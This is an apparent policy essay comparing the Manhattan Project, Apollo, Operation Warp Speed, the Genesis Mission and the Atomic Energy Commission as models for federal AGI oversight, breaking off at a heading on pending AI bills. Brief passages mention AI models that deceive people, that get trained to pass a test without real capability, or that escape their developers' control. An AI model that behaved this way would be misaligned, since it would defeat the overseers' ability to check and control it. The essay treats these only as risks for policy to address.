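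Proposals for a federal AGI commission seldom cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes it as an abortive attempt at what people would now call AGI. DARPA thought a big engineering effort could reach the goal, although researchers at the time barely understood what it would involve.

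### From a committee to a general

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who led the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee. It could pay universities and companies for weapons research, but it could not take a weapon into production. A year later Roosevelt made Bush director of a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) let the director sign contracts himself, under the president's supervision. The committee became part of the new office and now only recommended contracts. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, adapted from an Energy Department history, Bush had lobbied hard for the change.

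Bush then took uranium research away from the committee. He divided it among three Nobel laureates, Harold Urey, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who led work on different ways to make material for a bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Bush had the final say on recommendations for construction contracts. A group of five set broad policy: Bush, the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff and James Conant, who now chaired the research committee.

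By mid-1942 Bush and Conant had realised that the scientists' committee in charge of uranium lacked the resources for full-scale construction, and they turned to the army, according to the Nuclear Museum. In September the army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating for materials, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. A DX rating would give an AI contractor roughly the same advantage today.

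A history from the Y-12 weapons plant says Bush had not expected Groves and sought reassurance about him from senior officials. On 23 September the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up a Military Policy Committee above Groves, with Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, and one senior officer each from the army and navy. Groves sat with the committee and carried out its decisions.

| Body | Start | Who decided | Who could spend |
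|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Committee | June 1940 | The committee, under Bush | The committee, on research only |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development | June 1941 | Bush, under the president | Bush |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Groves, under the Military Policy Committee | The army's Corps of Engineers |
| Interim Committee | May 1945 | Nobody; it advised Stimson and the president | Nobody |

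The arrangement allowed fast decisions. At one meeting on 10 December 1942, according to minutes signed by Groves (1942), the members ordered a new site for the plutonium plant, set the size of another plant, planned intelligence work on Germany and decided to invite two British physicists. The arrangement also concentrated great power in very few people. At a later meeting, also minuted by Groves, the same five men discussed where to use the first bomb. They leaned towards a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, where deep water would make the bomb hard to salvage if it failed to explode.

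### Three methods at once

Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive. One route was to separate the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common form. Engineers could force uranium gas through fine barriers (gaseous diffusion), spin it in centrifuges, or bend beams of uranium with magnets (the electromagnetic method). The other route was to turn uranium into plutonium inside a reactor, then called a pile.

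Atomic Archive reports that in November 1942 the committee cancelled the centrifuge and sent the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) summarises the findings of a group of industrial engineers who reviewed the whole project that month. They thought diffusion had the best overall chance and that the pile might deliver first. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical because producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 cells. They wanted only a 110-cell plant to make samples for physicists, but the committee ordered 500 cells.

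The army later expanded that plant to more than 1,000 cells. The plant did the final enrichment of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, using material that other plants had partly enriched. The piles supplied plutonium for the first test, in July 1945, and for the Nagasaki bomb. If Groves had backed only diffusion, the method the engineers favoured, he would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945.

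Running several methods was expensive. Bush put the total cost at around $400 million, but warned that nobody could estimate it even approximately. Only $85 million was available, so he asked that the army be free to sign contracts for more money than it had. The cost was high partly because the estimated size of a useful bomb had grown in six months from 5–10 kilograms of explosive material to 15–25, which required larger plants. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December, and the cost eventually passed $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive. Bush was more accurate about timing, seeing a good chance that regular bomb production would begin before or during the first half of 1945.

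He also asked the government to take on the contractors' legal risks. One risk he mentioned, which he rated as very slight, was that the pile process could destroy all life over a large area of unknown size. He proposed considering an isolated site and having the government pay for any damage. This protected the companies but gave people living nearby no say, and secrecy kept them from objecting.

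The plan never required anyone to reconsider the race with Germany. Bush justified the hurry by saying Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though he admitted that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. If Congress justified an AGI programme by a race with China, the programme could likewise continue after that reason had disappeared.

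### What the scientists could advise

In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise him and President Truman on the bomb and on atomic energy after the war. Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton were full members. Four other physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, sat on a separate panel that gave technical advice but had no vote.

On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, scientists in Chicago proposed first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. The panel replied that it could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war, and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Oppenheimer later said that the panel had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. A July petition from about 70 of the Chicago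 scientists did not reach Truman before the bombing.

Giving the panel votes might not have changed the recommendation, because Bush, Conant and Karl Compton had votes and supported it. The only voting member who later dissented was Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, who wanted to warn Japan. The panel's larger handicap was that officials consulted it late, on a narrow question, and without giving it the information it needed to judge the alternatives. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AGI board would have binding votes from the start, but it would also need access to any intelligence the project's leaders used to justify moving quickly.

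### Apollo

The foreword to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) calls the wartime effort the organisational model for the "big science" that followed in the United States. NASA kept the central management and reliance on contractors but dropped most of the secrecy. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended.

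James Webb, NASA's administrator, dealt with Congress and the White House. From 1963 George Mueller ran the agency's human spaceflight office, and from 1964 an air force general, Samuel Phillips, directed Apollo day to day. Roughly nine-tenths of NASA's budget went to outside organisations. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the rocket. North American also built the spacecraft that carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lander. NASA kept enough engineers of its own to understand the companies' work.

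NASA compared the main ways of reaching the Moon on paper instead of building rival ships. In 1962 it chose to leave one ship in lunar orbit while a small lander went down. Kennedy's science adviser objected, but the agency went ahead. Engineers could calculate the weights and fuel in advance, so NASA could choose much earlier than Groves, who had to build his plants to find out which worked.

Apollo met its goal in July 1969, though a fire during a ground test in January 1967 had killed three astronauts. Phillips had sharply criticised the work of the contractor, North American, more than a year before the fire, but NASA also had a deadline to meet, and no outside regulator could stop the test. NASA investigated its own programme after the fire, and the first crewed flight took place 21 months after the accident.

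### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, oversaw the science, and General Gustave Perna handled manufacturing and distribution. They reported to the secretaries of health and defence. The split worked because the two jobs differed enough that neither man often had to overrule the other.

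The government backed six main vaccine candidates, two in each of three technologies, and paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer accepted no federal development money but signed a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. Moderna took both research money and orders.

The FDA authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the announcement, and Johnson & Johnson's two months later. Of the other three, Novavax's reached Americans in 2022, the FDA never authorised AstraZeneca's, and Sanofi's was never used in the United States. The government had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

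Unlike Groves and Phillips, Slaoui faced a regulator that could refuse to authorise a vaccine. In October 2020, despite resistance from the White House, the FDA required companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after vaccination, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. The FDA was in the same department as half of Warp Speed's leadership, so it was not fully independent, but its staff were not responsible for delivering a vaccine.

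### Whether AGI fits the pattern

In all three programmes, outsiders could check whether the government had reached its goal. A bomb exploded, astronauts came home, and vaccinated volunteers fell ill less often than unvaccinated ones. AGI has no agreed test of this kind. Congress could choose a set of tasks for a model to complete, but developers might train for the test without achieving the general ability it was meant to measure.

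Kennedy's goal also included the crew's safe return, and the equivalent for AGI would be that people keep control of it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that scientists agree little on how hard this is, and that Anthropic has said it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. She suggests that a project track warning signs, such as models that deceive people or safeguards that users easily bypass. Finding such signs could justify a pause, but a more capable model might still be unsafe even if none were found.

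The federal government was the only customer in the United States for the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb and Apollo's Moon rocket, so a contractor that disliked the specification had no other buyer. AGI developers sell to consumers, businesses and foreign customers. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, writes that the comparison with atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly" because the main companies, investment and intellectual property in AI are already in private hands.

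The Manhattan Project also had to draw on the expertise of private companies. Poneman points out that Roosevelt hired DuPont and Union Carbide because the government could not have managed the work alone. But DuPont had no existing business in atomic bombs, and it worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI company would give up control of its main product, perhaps to a project that also employed its rivals.

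Operation Warp Speed is the closest precedent, because rival companies already held most of the vaccine expertise, as they do with AGI. The government left the companies separate and bought their results. Doing the same with AGI would preserve several technical approaches and avoid a forced merger. But the vaccine contracts worked because officials knew what they wanted and the FDA could judge whether a vaccine met their requirements. Without a comparable test for AGI, advance purchases would speed up several developers while leaving them in charge of the design.

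Poneman makes a more modest proposal. The Energy Department's Idaho laboratory helps competing reactor companies while keeping each company's secrets from the others, and he thinks the department's other laboratories could do the same for AI developers. The laboratories could run secure tests on models from several companies, but each company would still decide whether to train its next model.

Federal law shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits during the pandemic, much as Bush had wanted to protect his contractors. AGI contractors would probably ask for similar protection. If they got it, they would have less reason to be careful with a technology whose accidents could spread far beyond the laboratory.

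A crash programme also needs science that is ready for engineering. Levin and Maas argue that no sum of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists in 1932 could not yet break the problem into parts for large teams to work on at once. By December 1942 they could divide the work this way. A pile had sustained a chain reaction, and physicists estimated at least a 95% chance that the separated uranium would explode. The vaccine makers likewise started with years of research on related viruses.

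Levin and Maas judged in 2020 that AGI probably required more basic research. Their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, since wealthy companies would surely invest more if AGI were close. Companies have since invested far more, so by this measure AGI looks much closer to being an engineering problem. Investors can be wrong, and Levin and Maas also allow that AGI may depend on one last theoretical discovery that extra money would not speed up. Companies know much better how to make models more capable than how to guarantee control of them, so a crash programme would be most effective at increasing capability, which is already advancing faster.

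Political agreement is the condition AGI is furthest from meeting. War united the government behind the atomic project, and Congress gave Warp Speed emergency money in a pandemic. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of national output at their peaks, according to Levin and Maas. Apollo shows that leaders can agree without much public enthusiasm. Polls in the 1960s seldom found a majority who thought it worth the cost, but support among leaders outlasted Kennedy. The president, the Democrats in Congress and the heads of the leading companies disagree even on whether to hurry AGI development.

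### The Genesis Mission

President Trump has already launched a national programme to use AI in scientific discovery. His order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy (2025) said the same day that the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

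The order divides the leadership between the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who provides "general leadership", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who carries out the mission, Tech Policy Press reported. Darío Gil, Wright's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the mission. The order required the Energy Department to build a platform that gives researchers supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories, and to demonstrate it on at least one problem within 270 days.

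Gil attracted more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winning projects in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, uses AI to help build nuclear plants faster and more safely.

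Another 12 awards, worth $159 million, followed in October. They include a simulation of a fusion device, software to run particle accelerators and tools to design enzymes. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only as the official word for AI.

AI companies take part mainly as suppliers. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that by late November the total had reached $2.5 billion and the mission's consortium had grown to about 70 organisations. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Much of the industry contribution is access to computers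 and existing models, so its dollar value depends on the prices the companies set for their own products.

Genesis has a weaker goal than any of the earlier programmes, because there is no agreed way to tell whether science has become twice as productive. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define success by a single breakthrough. Gil applies the goal to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year, most of which comes from businesses that the Energy Department does not control. A broad collection of projects may suit science better than a single target, but it makes failure hard to recognise.

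Congress has not fully backed the mission either. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three offices. Meanwhile, the department continued at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil wants a bipartisan law that would let the mission outlast this administration, and told FedScoop that funding limits its scale. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed claims that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

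The mission includes some AI development, because the order calls for models trained on scientific data. But it gives Gil no authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next, and the companies that supply him can pursue AGI separately. His role resembles that of a large research customer with unusually good laboratories. Trump could add AGI to the mission's goals in a new order, and the department's secure supercomputers would be a useful start. But Gil would still need Congress to provide far more money and, if he were to direct the companies' work too, authority over them.

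## The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and policed one technology

The Atomic Energy Commission had a large budget to develop one technology and legal authority over every other American who wanted to work on it, and the Genesis Mission has neither. From January 1947 to January 1975, the commission built the country's nuclear weapons, ran most of its nuclear research and decided who else could handle plutonium and enriched uranium. No other American commission has had so much control over a technology for so long, which makes its record the best available test of what a commission might do with AGI.

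### Why Congress chose civilians

When the war ended, the army still ran the Manhattan Project. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill for a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, who could be a serving officer. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. They had worked under army secrecy for years and feared that officers would put weapons ahead of everything else and prosecute physicists for discussing their research. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill for a full-time commission, and President Truman came to support it. Then, in early 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets, and McMahon had to give the armed forces a formal role to get his bill passed.

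The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred commissioners from any other employment, which in effect kept out serving military officers, though it did not say that commissioners must be civilians. The president nominated the five members and the Senate confirmed them. After the first two years they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The act had no party-balance rule.

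The president and the military both limited the commissioners' power. An officer had to lead the division responsible for military uses, and the commission had to keep a committee from the War and Navy departments informed about its weapons work. If that committee objected to something, the secretary of either department could appeal to the president. The president also chose the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day, and the commissioners could only recommend his dismissal. Most important, the commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

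### A government monopoly

Congress gave the commission ownership of all fissile material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), including any that private researchers produced. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private laboratories could have small amounts for research or medicine, but the commission had to take the material back if they broke the safety rules.

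The secrecy rules also covered private work. All data on making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power counted as "restricted data" from the start, unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The act also stopped the government from sharing industrial know-how with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, lost access to American research but built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

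Most of the people who did the commission's work were employed by contractors. The commission kept the Manhattan Project's system of contracts, under which the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, General Electric ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington state, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The act required the companies that produced fissile material to accept frequent inspections and follow the commission's safety and security rules. The Energy Department still works this way. Poneman writes that some 14,000 federal officials supervise, "at least theoretically", more than 95,000 contractors at its laboratories.

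### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort.

The advisers met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. They had much better information than the scientific panel of 1945, because they heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department's counsellor before they reached a view. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even. Nobody could be sure a design worked without building and exploding it. Once one worked, engineers could make the explosion larger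 by adding cheap fuel.

All eight committee members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it, saying it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that the country could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb just as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought the promise should depend on a Soviet pledge to do the same, and believed the United States could probably detect a test if the Soviet Union broke its word. The same report called for more fissile material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so the committee was not against nuclear weapons in general.

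The commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Their memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (Lilienthal, 1949), records that the chairman, David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing it at that time. Smyth, the only physicist among them, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to first approach the Soviet Union in secret about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean thought that giving up the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

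The commissioners normally decided which new weapons to develop after consulting the Defense Department. This time all five accepted that the decision belonged to the president. They also had reason to involve him quickly, because members of Congress who had visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos were pressing for an immediate programme. Strauss then wrote separately to Truman in favour of the bomb. In Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he argues that scientists had also described the atomic bomb as uniquely destructive when they first imagined it.

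Truman put the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes, they recommended that work go ahead, although Lilienthal told Truman of his doubts. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman cited his duty as commander in chief and told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, wording that suggested nothing had changed. His letter to Lilienthal that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman* (Truman, 1950), added that the Defense Department would help decide the scale and pace of the programme. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

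When the commission and the president differed, the president decided. Limits on his power to dismiss commissioners made no difference, because the law required his consent for weapons work and the commissioners never claimed a right to refuse him. The commission's split made the decision easier for Truman, who could side with two commissioners against three. The split also reduced the commission's independence, since it now had to agree the pace of the work with the Defense Department. Congress would have to decide how much authority to give an AGI commission over the president. If the law made the commission's refusal to permit a training run final, a president could not simply overrule it. If the law instead treated AGI as a weapon that the commission built on the president's instructions, the commission could do little more than advise against building it.

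The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York) that the advisers had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited until the Soviet Union tested such a bomb and still caught up in time. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since the United States could perhaps have waited safely even if its restraint did not stop the Soviet programme.

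The dispute later harmed Oppenheimer, who had led the advisers. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recounts that at the commission's 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, its lawyer questioned him closely about the report's statement that nobody should ever produce the bomb. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) reports that the commission, now chaired by Strauss, voted four to one against him. The majority cited his character and associations and denied punishing him for his opinions. Even so, any scientist who advised the commission could now see that dissent might be used as evidence of disloyalty. An AGI commission would face the same problem if it controlled the security clearances of the advisers it relied on to raise objections.

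### Private reactors and the dual mandate

Under the 1946 act, companies could not run nuclear power stations, because uranium reactors make plutonium and the law forbade the commission to license any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. By 1954 the case for a government monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and Republicans, who controlled Congress, preferred private ownership, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article. President Eisenhower also wanted to show the world that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

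The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until a 1964 law. The commission had to develop weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry. The last two jobs were its dual mandate. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the three roles as "inseparable and incompatible". They were inseparable because only the commission's own laboratories had the expertise to write safety rules, and incompatible because strict rules would raise the price of the reactors it was trying to persuade companies to buy.

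Few companies rushed into nuclear power, so the commission offered them free research and waived its charges for fuel. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for any one accident at $560 million and made the government responsible for most of that amount. The commission also regulated these companies, and after spending years drawing them into a risky business, it would find it awkward to tell them that their reactors were unsafe.

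The first serious test came in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety found too little evidence that it could run safely there. The commission gave the companies a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advice private. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law, as the NRC records, and made the commission publish the committee's reports on licence applications. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the commission would still have to be satisfied about safety before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favour the company. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a dangerous release of radiation.

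### Safety studies and the courts

The commission did study how bad a reactor accident could be. A 1957 report by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. That estimate assumed that a large share of the radioactive material escaped, which the report called extremely unlikely. An update in 1964 and 1965, for the much larger reactors that companies were then planning, raised the worst case to as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission told Congress in general terms that the damage could be greater than in the earlier study, but did not release the new work until 1973, when it faced a demand under the Freedom of Information Act.

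There was a reasonable argument for withholding the update, which described what could happen but not how likely it was, so a reader might have mistaken the worst case for a forecast. But the commission was not a neutral judge of what the public should see, because publication would have hurt an industry it was trying to build.

In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a better study. Rasmussen's team traced the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated the odds of each. In the final version, they estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission's own regulatory staff reviewed the 1974 draft with help from outside experts, and the agency released their comments under the title *Reactor Safety Study* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Internal criticism was therefore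 possible even near the end of the commission's existence. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary after reviewers found that the team had understated how uncertain its numbers were, but the method is still in use.

The commission also fell short on environmental review. A new law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the commission's rules let its licensing boards ignore many of these effects unless somebody raised them, and accept other agencies' standards for matters such as water pollution. Residents near the Calvert Cliffs plant, which a utility was building on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971, a federal appeals court held that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The commission then had to review the environmental effects of dozens of plants itself, and for many months it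 could license very few of them.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman the following month, chose not to appeal. That autumn he told the nuclear industry that the commission existed to serve the public interest and that the companies should solve their own problems. The commission's attitude changed quickly once a new chairman wanted it to, which suggests the law had never required it to interpret its duties so narrowly.

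### The emergency cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the core can lose its coolant and overheat even after the chain reaction stops. Emergency pumps are supposed to flood the core in time. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, so the pumps mattered far more than they had in the 1950s. The NRC says the arguments over them were often bitter.

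In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. Steam pressure drove most of the emergency cooling water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. The model was far too small to prove that a real reactor would behave the same way, but the computer programs that companies used to show their plants were safe had not predicted the result. In June 1971 the commission issued interim rules, and critics demanded a public hearing.

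The sessions ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists helped environmental organisations cross-examine witnesses from the companies and the commission. Several specialists from the commission's laboratories admitted that they doubted the interim rules. The sessions also revealed that Milton Shaw, who ran the commission's reactor development, had given priority to the breeder, a future reactor that would make more fuel than it used, while safety research on existing designs was underfunded. In one set of meeting minutes from the NRC's files, a speaker tells reactor safety advisers that work on emergency cooling has not gone fast enough.

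In the final rules, the commission lowered the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and tightened the calculations companies had to submit. It also took safety research away from Shaw, who resigned. Tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, which began in late 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than the calculations had predicted, so the commission's judgement about the pumps had been roughly right. But it had licensed dozens of large reactors before it had the evidence, and it lost much public trust when its own experts contradicted it.

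### The split of 1974

In 1961 the commission tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. Its director of regulation stopped reporting to the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes. But both men still reported to the same five commissioners, who remained responsible for the success of nuclear power as well as its safety.

Congress finally split the commission as much because of the price of oil as because of safety. President Nixon asked Congress in June 1973 for one agency to manage energy research, and an Arab oil embargo that autumn made the request urgent. The commission's laboratories would form the core of the new agency, so Congress had to put the regulators in a separate one. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 and the two successors opened on 19 January 1975. The research agency became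 part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

| | 1946 act | 1954 act | 1974 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds weapons | The commission | The commission | The research agency, later the Energy Department |
| Who can own a power reactor | In practice, only the commission | Licensed companies | Licensed companies |
| Who promotes nuclear power | The commission | The commission | The research agency |
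| Who licenses reactors | The commission | The commission | The NRC |

The NRC (2014) credits the separation with ensuring credible oversight of the industry, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. It began with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licences. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The staff's habits had changed much more slowly than the regulator's legal duties. The NRC has recently lost some of its independence from the White House.

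### Two verdicts on the commission

The commission succeeded in building what Congress asked it to build. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 31,000 two decades later. The commission's researchers produced the first electricity from a nuclear reactor in 1951, and the navy's first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955. About 50 commercial reactors were running when the commission closed. It also left a network of laboratories that still does much of the country's research in physics and computing.

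In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic credit the 1954 framework with helping the United States safely innovate and lead in civilian and military nuclear technology. They think AI needs similarly clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial development. Poneman also sees the 1954 act as a model, and wants Congress to write comprehensive AI rules early because engineers have found it costly to add security to the internet after the fact. He ran a uranium enrichment company for eight years, so he knows the framework well but also made his living in the industry it created.

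The commission gave investors a stable set of rules, but the rules alone did not create the industry, which also needed subsidies, government fuel and a limit on liability. AI companies have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars without any of these. The claim that the framework was safe is also hard to accept when applied to the commission's own activities. In March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout made islanders ill and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger, and in 1990 Congress agreed to compensate those who later developed certain cancers.

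Secrecy made such failures easier to hide. In a 1947 memo, a commission official ordered staff not to release documents about radiation experiments on people if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Neither reason involved keeping secrets from the Soviet Union. The commission's weapons plants also needed no licence, and waste from the plants at Hanford leaked into the ground for years. According to the Department of Energy (2025), more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including the stockpile, research and cleanup.

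The commission's trouble came from its own leaders rather than from capture by industry, because they had chosen the technology, spent public money on it and staked their reputations on it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pressed for more work on safety and for a different type of reactor. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a leader of the congressional committee that oversaw the commission, told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. The breeder reactor favoured by Milton Shaw, the commission's head of reactor development, never became a commercial success, and Congress stopped funding the main breeder project in 1983.

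On balance, the record supports giving one body the power to build when the government knows what it wants, but it gives much less support to letting that body judge whether its own work is safe. The most useful corrections came from a court, outside scientists and, eventually, Congress, none of which the commission controlled.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the commission's legal tools would suit AI. Congress let it add new substances to the definition of fissile material, so the law could cover new discoveries in physics. An AI statute could similarly let a directing body change its computing threshold as developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power. The contracts with inspection rights would also work for AI, as would publishing independent safety advice before a licensing decision.

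The two-stage licence is a more doubtful model. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, much like the separate approvals Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for AI models. Douglas's warning about momentum would apply to a company that had just spent a billion dollars on a training run. The first permit would matter even more for AI, because a half-trained model may already be dangerous, whereas an unfinished reactor has no fuel in it.

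Safety standards would be harder to write for AGI than for reactors. The emergency cooling hearings took 18 months, even though everyone involved agreed that overheating was the danger and that a thermometer could measure it. Researchers have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape its developers' control. A commission would have to rely more on expert judgement, so it would be more important that experts could disagree without losing their jobs or clearances.

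The greatest difference is what the government would have to control. Fissile material is scarce, and making it takes large plants. An inventory can reveal a theft of uranium, though the accounting could fail badly. In 1965 inspectors found that a private plant in Pennsylvania could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The 1946 act required the commission to take material back from anyone who used it unsafely, but officials could not be sure of recovering every copy of a model once it had spread.

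Advanced chips are a closer match for uranium, because few factories can make them and officials can count them. A commission that controlled the chips could decide who trained the largest models. It would have far less control over who used a trained model, because running a copy takes much less computing power than training the original.

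## Bills for a federal body that could license or halt AI development

Three bills before Congress would give federal officials some of the power over AI companies that the Atomic Energy Commission once had over reactor owners. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make a company get permission before it built an advanced system. The FRONTIER Act would let the company start, but the commerce secretary could order it to stop if the work became dangerous enough. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing before release. Congress had passed none of them by the beginning of December 2026, and any it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

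### Permission before building

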